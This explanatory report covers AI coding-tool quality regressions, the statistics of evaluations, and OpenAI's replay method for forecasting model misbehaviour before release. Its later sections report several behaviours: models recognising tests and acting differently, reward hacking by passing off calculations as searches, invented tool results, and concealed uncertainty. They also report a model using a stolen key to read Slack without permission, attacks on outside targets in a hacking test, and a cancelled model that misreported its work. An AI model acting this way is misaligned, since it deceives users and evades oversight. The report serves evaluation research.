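Claude Code works through a programming job in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing. Before it acts, the model writes out some reasoning, and an "effort" setting controls how much. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high. For some users, the model then reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium and told users so in a dialog box.

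Soon afterwards, users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that the changelog entry for that day listed API users and business customers, so some individual subscribers may have waited longer than the postmortem implies.

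The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money for people returning to a session after a break. The service normally keeps a conversation in a temporary store, or cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. After an hour without activity the cached copy is gone, and the next message is expensive. Anthropic therefore decided to shorten the text at that point by deleting old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program deleted old reasoning again at every later turn. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

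The same bug made users run out of their allowance faster, because text that keeps changing can't be served from the cache. Also on 26 March, Anthropic had separately announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at busy times of day. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Either change could explain why a user's allowance ran out faster that week, but the bug was not yet public.

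The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to its system prompt limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who claimed the length instructions were still in place after that.

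Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, but for much of that time its staff publicly denied that it was weakening its models. On 11 April, a day after the fix for the reasoning bug, an engineer on the team wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims. On 16 April, the day the length limit shipped, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged only the change of default and denied any link to a shortage of computing power. LeadDev pointed out that the postmortem came out on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. According to Fortune (2026), users said they had felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several had cancelled their subscriptions.

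The popular theory was that Anthropic secretly ran a weaker model when demand was high. The company denied this in both postmortems, and nobody has produced evidence for it. Still, the March change did trade some quality for speed and lower token use. Anthropic had announced the change, but users who missed the dialog box noticed only the effects.

### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic ran evaluations, reviewed its code, released changes in stages and had staff use the product. Each check failed for its own reasons.

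In 2025 the evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a wrong word on the way to a correct answer, the scoring rule marks the answer correct. Anthropic also did not run quality tests continuously on the live service, which is the only place a routing error occurs. Tests sent directly to a working server bypass the routing and get normal answers.

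The evaluations did detect the effect of changing the default effort. Medium effort scored slightly lower but responded much faster, and Anthropic decided that the tradeoff was worth making. The company misjudged what programmers would accept, and more test tasks would not have corrected this. The length limit, however, passed several weeks of internal testing with no drop in any of the evaluations Anthropic ran. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

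Someone who runs 20 unrelated evaluations on an unchanged system should expect about one to cross the usual threshold for significance by chance, so a drop in a single test would be weak evidence. But this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a much less likely explanation, and removing one line from a prompt is an easy precaution.

Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests all missed the bug that discarded reasoning. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of its history, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so someone reading only one of them had little chance of seeing it. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change along with the code of the related systems, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it was a single test on a change already known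 to be bad, and it did not measure how many harmless changes the same reviewer would have flagged.

Anthropic also releases changes to small groups first. That did not help in 2025, when wrong answers triggered no error codes. A small trial may not produce the batch sizes at which the approximate method failed. The traffic change of 29 August was a routine server adjustment, and Anthropic did not at first connect it with that day's spike in complaints. In 2026 the company promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

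Staff used Claude Code every day, but many were not using the public version. An internal experiment affected how the program queued messages. A separate change to how it displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed the bug even when they tried the public build. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

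In both episodes, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation. Suppose that misrouted requests were wrong ten percentage points more often than others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, that would add 800 errors per million answers. At the example reporting rates in the first section, those errors would add about 15 complaints to the usual 1,950, and a count of that size typically varies by about 44 in either direction by chance. With 16% misrouted, there would be about 300 extra complaints, enough to notice. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any single cause.

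Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers knew that people were unhappy but often couldn't see the exchanges that had made them so. Users who pressed thumbs-down or typed the bug-reporting command gave them something to examine. Most users would want to keep these rules, and in 2025 Anthropic promised better tools for investigating reports within them. In 2026 it said that users had made the fixes possible by sending reports through the feedback command or posting examples that others could reproduce.

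After the first episode, Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the live service. In 2026, those measures may have helped it confirm immediately that the API and the servers were working properly, but the new faults were in the program built on top of them.

### How large a test would have to be

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The noise comes from the limited number of tasks, and a standard formula gives the number needed. To compare two versions on separate sets of tasks, each version needs about

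*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

tasks, where *p* is the usual score and *d* is the drop the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a test of two equally good versions raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test catches a real drop of size *d* four times in five.

Suppose the usual score is 80%. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example again assumes that they score ten points lower, at 70%. When 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points, and the formula gives 9,800 tasks per version. When the share is 0.8%, the average falls by 0.08 points, and the test needs about 3.9 million tasks per version. Because *d* is squared in the formula, a drop half as large needs four times as many tasks. If misrouted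 answers were 20 points worse, both task counts would fall to a quarter.

If the 3% drop from the length limit is read as three points on the same scale, detecting it takes about 2,800 tasks per version. Running that many is practical for short questions but much less so for programming tasks on which an agent may work for an hour.

A paired test reduces the number of tasks needed by giving both versions the same ones. Some tasks are easy and some are nearly impossible, so a comparison between separate sets is noisier because one version may get harder tasks by chance. Only the tasks on which the two versions get different results count. The formula stays the same, except that the share of such tasks replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.32 here. Suppose the old version succeeds and the new one fails on 5% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 2%. The results then differ on 7% of tasks, and the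 new version is three points worse.

| Situation | Average drop | Tasks per version, separate sets | Same tasks, results differ on 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests misrouted | 0.08 points | 3,920,000 | 860,000 |
| 16% of requests misrouted | 1.6 points | 9,800 | 2,100 |
| Length limit in the prompt | 3 points | 2,800 | 610 |

The saving depends on that 7%. If a model's answers to the same question vary between runs, its results will differ on many tasks, and the more tasks this affects, the less pairing saves. Testers can reduce this problem by running each task several times and averaging the results, which requires no new tasks.

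Even with pairing, detecting the routing error in its first weeks would take an impractical number of tasks, because 99.2% of the test requests would go to healthy servers. If engineers suspect the servers for long documents, they can avoid this problem by sending one set of tasks straight to those servers and another to the ordinary ones. The full ten-point difference then shows up, and the formula gives only about 250 tasks on each side, or nearer 290 after allowing for the greater spread of results at the lower score.

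Testers can find some faults without judging whether answers are correct. A program can search answers to English questions for Thai or Chinese characters, and Anthropic added such a check to its release process. If the characters appear in one answer in 10,000, a search of 30,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testers could have found the reasoning bug with one session by leaving it idle for an hour, continuing it for a few turns, and checking whether the newer reasoning was still there.

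An engineer has to suspect a particular fault before writing a targeted test for it, and can learn of that fault from a complaint but not from an average score. A user who writes that Claude forgets why it made an edit after the user takes a lunch break has nearly described the test. A few such reports can be more useful to an engineer than another thousand general tasks.

### Measurements by users

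Users tried to measure the decline themselves without waiting for Anthropic. Some ran benchmarks, and others went through the logs that Claude Code keeps on their machines.

The most widely shared benchmark result was misleading because it compared scores from different sets of tasks. On 12 April 2026, the account behind BridgeBench, a test of how often models invent facts, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first score was based on six tasks and the second on 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that change seemed to come from a single invented answer, and nobody had repeated the test.

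*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a more careful test by the company MarginLab, which runs 50 programming tasks a day in Claude Code itself and combines the results by week and by month. To count as significant, a change in score must be about 13.8 points for a single day, about 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks), or about 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). Even then, the test will detect a real drop exactly as large as the threshold only about half the time.

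The length limit lasted four days, long enough for 200 tasks. With that many tasks the threshold would be between six and seven points, so a three-point drop would not have reached it. The same drop on four days out of 28 would have lowered the monthly average by about 0.4 points. The lower default effort lasted 34 days, so the tracker might have detected it if the loss was more than about two points and the tracker's baseline dated from before 4 March. The tracker would probably have missed the reasoning bug, however long the bug lasted, because benchmark tasks don't normally pause for an hour partway through.

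The longest analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD. On 2 April she posted a study of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file. She argued that from February the model had been reasoning less and had shifted to changing code without studying it first.

Her estimate of how much Claude reasoned is the weakest part of her analysis. It showed a fall of about 67% by late February, and a popular post on X soon presented a figure of 67% as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News that a setting in the program hid the model's reasoning from users and kept it out of the files saved on their machines. An analysis of those files would find less reasoning even if the model was doing as much as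 before. Cherny did not say when the hiding began, though, so it may not account for a fall in February.

Her counts of what the model did are harder to dismiss, because hiding the reasoning doesn't affect them. Claw Times reports that the average number of times the model read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. The team also had a script that caught the model giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for permission it didn't need. TechRadar reports that the script caught no such cases in early March and around ten a day afterwards. The rise began on 8 March, four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort.

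InfoQ concluded that the symptoms match the causes Anthropic confirmed. That seems fair for March, though these sessions were one team's real work, and the jobs may have become harder. The count also starts at exactly zero, so it needs a check that the script was recording the same way beforehand. The match is weaker for February, when none of the faults in the postmortem existed yet.

On February 9, Anthropic had started letting Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason at each turn, which it calls adaptive thinking. In another reply, Cherny reported reading five conversations that a user had sent in, all with effort set to high. The turns in which the model had invented facts, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. He suspected that the model was sometimes reasoning too little, and the company was investigating. The postmortem doesn't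 list this as a cause. Five conversations chosen because they went wrong can't show whether skipping reasoning caused the errors, since the model may also skip it on thousands of easy turns that go right.

A GitHub user examined nearly 120,000 requests recorded on two machines and concluded that in early March Claude Code had shortened the life of its cache from an hour to five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed a deliberate change on 6 March. He disputed that it made the product more expensive, arguing that keeping text for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the program reuses it enough. The cache setting was much easier to establish than a change in quality because it is recorded directly in the logs.

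Outside testers also can't be certain which model they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026, when a safety filter flagged a question to Claude Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have attributed the older model's mistakes to the new one. Reddit users complained that Claude Code uses the cheaper Haiku model for some subtasks, which they could see only by switching on detailed logging.

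### Earlier complaints without a confirmed cause

Real faults caused much of the decline in quality that Claude's users noticed in 2025 and 2026. Earlier waves of complaints were similar, but for several of them nobody found a change in the model. The models involved have long been out of date.

In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied making significant changes to models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Towards the end of the year, users complained that ChatGPT was lazy and, when asked for a program, would write part of it and leave them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was not intentional. In January 2024 it released a version meant to reduce the laziness.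 So the complaints may well have described a real problem, even though the model had not changed while they were growing. A popular theory held that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. One developer's test seemed to support this, but others who repeated it found no reliable effect.

Earlier in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many people took as proof of decline. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so neither was doing the mathematics. Both would have scored poorly on a test that also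 included numbers that weren't prime.

The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. The critics noted that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running unedited but were little evidence of whether the code was correct. The researchers had shown that the model's behaviour changed considerably in three months, which mattered to anyone whose software depended on the old format. But these two tests could not show whether the model had become less able.

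Claude had an unexplained wave of complaints in August 2024. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a Reddit post claiming that Claude forgot tasks and struggled with basic code. Many users agreed with the post. Anthropic said it had found no widespread problem and had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the software that ran it. Similar complaints had come and gone that April, and some users later said that performance had returned to normal.

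The Decoder suggests that people get used to what a model can do and then expect more of it. Chance also produces complaints. If a model fails 20% of tasks and each user gives it ten a day, about 3.3% of users will see it fail at least half the time on any one day. Among 100,000 users, that is about 3,300 people a day with good reason to think something has broken, and the rest are unlikely to post about an ordinary day. A forum can therefore fill up with sincere reports of decline while the error rate stays the same.

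OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of its programming assistant, Codex, falls between these cases and Claude's. Complaints had grown since a new model launched on 15 September, and the company assigned a team to investigate them full time, although neither its own use of Codex nor its main product figures showed a problem. It moved all staff onto the same setup as outside customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that had produced the answer. Soon they were sorting more than 100 reports a day.

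Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service. The program was summarising long conversations more often to make room, and tests showed that quality fell with each summary. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the change came from users connecting more outside tools to the assistant.

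*Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch), a user's dated account, describes a fault that even that search missed. The fault shipped on 1 October in a security measure that ran each time the released program started, and it was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. On 8 January 2026 the user reported the cause, along with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI's repository shows a fix the next day.

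## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's errors

OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery of April 2025, and Anthropic's missed most of the faults in Claude, partly because the test tasks did not resemble what users were doing. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a way to test a new model on real conversations before release. The company takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave in use. It can check the forecast after release.

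### How a replay works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method and test it on ChatGPT. They randomly sample user messages from recent conversations, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write its own answer. For example, if a user asked for a cake recipe, received one, and then asked what could replace the eggs, the new model might answer the question about eggs with the old model's recipe still in the conversation.

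An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, the team writes instructions for a grader, another AI model, then keeps them fixed. The grader labels every answer, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's real answers.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's software removed identifying details, and the sample included only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

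The list has 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search or falsely claiming to have finished a job. No category covers honest mistakes, such as giving an income limit as £30,000 when the real figure is different. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggests that the technique could forecast any property of a model's answers, but forecasting ordinary errors would require giving the grader the correct answer to each question.

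### Why ordinary tests mispredict rates

OpenAI usually tests for banned content with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The set is useful for checking whether a new model has improved on difficult cases, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content, about 60 times its rate in real use. For graphic violence, the test rate was more than 1,200 times the real one. Because the ratio varies so much between categories, no single conversion factor can turn these scores into a forecast.

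Hand-written tests can also miss faults in a new model that nobody thought to look for. Replays let a developer cover more situations by running more conversations, which takes computing power instead of staff time.

Models can also recognise tests. In some tests for dishonesty, a model's written reasoning mentions that someone is probably checking its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will get a misleadingly good score.

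Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also had a monitor check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real use | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench (programming) |
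|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The top row shows whether the model can spot a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. The model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the conversation usually involved homework or someone trying out the chatbot.

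The comparison left out the Challenging Prompts, the test OpenAI would otherwise have used to forecast banned content. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its own evaluations already come from real conversations and don't have this problem. The figures are therefore good evidence that replays look more natural than artificial tests, but not that they look more natural than the Challenging Prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

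The researchers first checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of banned content changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the test, so it couldn't show any change. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. With the other categories on the researchers' list included, the replays were right for 84% of changes this large.

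Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If a forecast of 10 per 100,000 answers is off by 1.5-fold, the real rate is about 7 or 15. A ratio suits rare events because being wrong by 5 per 100,000 matters much more when the real rate is 5 than when it is 300. The median error was 1.5-fold, so half the forecasts were off by at least that much.

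The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000. The column for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming no change.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold |
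| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0-fold |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |

The top row shows the method's best result. Answers that misstated or invented tool results became three times as common, and the replays predicted the new rate almost exactly. But emotional dependence, a problem OpenAI was slow to notice in 2025, more than doubled, although the replays had predicted a slight fall.

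Overall, the replays did not forecast better than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score, which measures how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were right, was slightly worse. The researchers emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, where the replays were closer in eight. Developers most need to know about these changes, but the comparison favours the replays, because a forecast of no change is at least 1.5-fold off in every one of those categories. Nobody knows before release which categories they will be. In the other nine, the replays were closer in only three.

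The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved its replay software and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The later forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts in eight of nine categories, which would be unlikely by chance. The team then corrected a mistake in its calculation of what the Challenging Prompts predicted, which reduced the wins to six of nine, and it no longer treats the comparison as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before release beat the Challenging Prompts in seven of nine categories, but the difference in average scores was small enough to be due to chance.

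### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 would use its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the scoring was meant to encourage.

Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations from before GPT-5.1's release with GPT-5.1 writing the replies, and their automated audit found the fault. OpenAI would have known about it before release if it had been using this method. This shows that old conversations can reveal a fault in a new model that the old model didn't have. But the result rests on one fairly common fault, and the researchers call it limited evidence of what the audit can catch.

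For GPT-5.4, the replays forecast the same fault much less accurately, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The rates should have been about the same as in real use, but in several categories they were not, which suggests that the replay software treated the model differently from the live service. This accounted for most of the largest errors. If the replays had matched the live service, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in how the two systems generated answers, which they fixed too late for these forecasts.

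### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may run commands and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. To replay the task exactly, the tester would need to restore everything the agent used to its original state, including websites that have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had another AI model stand in for the tools. When the new model runs a command, the stand-in writes a plausible result. To make the results realistic, they gave the stand-in the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had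 to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used a version of this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 employee tasks with Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, a difference much too large to be chance. In one of the 34, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Milder misbehaviour was also less common with Astra,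 at 13.6% of tasks against 19.5% with Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and keys more often.

In these replays, however, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so these suspicions alone don't explain the improvement.

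That check covers only suspicions that the model writes down. The same document reports that Astra is much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. Testers told each model to follow a rule while reasoning, such as alternating upper and lower case. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra may therefore be able to suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI gives more weight to the results from its judge, Sol, which mistook Astra's replay for the real transcript 42.6% of the time. But Astra might notice differences that Sol misses.

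Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, tested Astra for deception and found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers had collected these by offering people free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of the conversations, then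 compared the results with the rates in private data.

The old conversations were still useful for forecasting. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies to them at a rate similar to its real one, although WildChat predates the fault by more than a year. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues covering three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

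Replaying past conversations worked much less well for faults connected with tools or long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, and the forecast errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

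Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader saw only the answers and tool calls, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies. They used 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Their ranking of the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct, almost matched Petri's. Both methods may be measuring some general tendency to behave well. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

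The judge was an OpenAI model that graded both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 may well share any bias toward OpenAI's models. They have not checked whether WildChat predicts the real error rates of other companies' models, because those companies hold the data.

### Limits of the method

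Replaying past conversations misses most rare failures, as do other tests before release. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. Even above that level, the counts are small. For extremist content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6. That forecast is equivalent to two or three answers in a sample of 200,000, so one more flagged answer would have raised it by a third or more.

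Testers have to construct very rare or dangerous situations themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. A replay of employees' everyday coding tasks would rarely include such a situation. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rate in real conditions could differ.

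Users may also behave differently with a new model. If it is warmer, people may confide in it more, and the old conversations contain no examples of what they would say. Each replay ends after one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. This may partly explain why the forecast for emotional dependence was too low, though the researchers report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt. The variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations, because older ones may already be out of date.

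Comparing the forecast with real use can miss errors made by the grader. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 answers contain a lie, and that the grader catches all of them but also flags one honest answer in 10,000. It flags about 20 answers per 100,000, and half of those flags are mistakes. Because the same grader labels the replays and the real answers, both rates come out at about 20 and the forecast looks perfect. Only people reading a sample of the answers would discover that the real rate is 10. For lies in particular, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to show what it believed, which becomes weaker evidence as models learn to control what they write.

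A company launching its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay, but even a small organisation that already runs one can use the method. The city with the housing benefit chatbot could take last month's questions from its logs, have a proposed new model answer them, and ask a caseworker to mark a random sample of a few hundred answers. Because the caseworker knows the rules, this would measure wrong answers as well as misbehaviour.

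### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, after internal testing. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

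The model that OpenAI decided not to release was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up at the first obstacle. A model that stops to ask at every step is safer but less useful, so training that reduces one fault can increase the other.

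In April 2025, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than testers' doubts about ChatGPT. This time the test results were bad, which made them harder to overrule. OpenAI had also been under scrutiny since the summer, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Neither news report gives the model's scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly it failed. The reports also don't say whether replays influenced the decision.

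OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1's release, so the delay did not fully solve the problem, though OpenAI judged the new model fit for release.

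Nobody can check whether cancelling GPT-6.1 was necessary, because a cancelled model has no public conversations to compare with its forecasts. Researchers could make that comparison for GPT-5.4, and some forecasts turned out to be far too low. If developers release only models that are forecast to do well, they will find out when a forecast was too optimistic but seldom when it was too pessimistic. Carefully monitored use by employees could provide some of the missing evidence, although employees mostly use these models for different work than the public does.

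## AI note-takers in medicine: clinicians' reports compared with audits

OpenAI could check its forecasts against graded samples of real conversations. The main check on the AI note-takers that many doctors now use is the doctor, who should read each note before signing it.

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and labels who said what. A language model then writes a clinical note under the usual headings, such as the patient's history, the examination and the treatment plan. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the record that other doctors rely on.

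The argument for trusting a doctor's signature on an AI-written note is that the doctor was in the room and remains responsible for the note. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), the president of the Canadian Medical Association compares checking an AI scribe's notes to correcting a medical student's. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulation in Great Britain also relies on the doctor's review, since a scribe that summarises a consultation for review does not count as a medical device. If the doctor misses an error, there may be nobody else to catch it.

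### Doctors' comments at one hospital system

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed into their AI scribe's app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used a scribe made by Abridge in 50,123 patient visits. They commented on the notes from 467 of those visits (0.93%). Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments, nearly a third.

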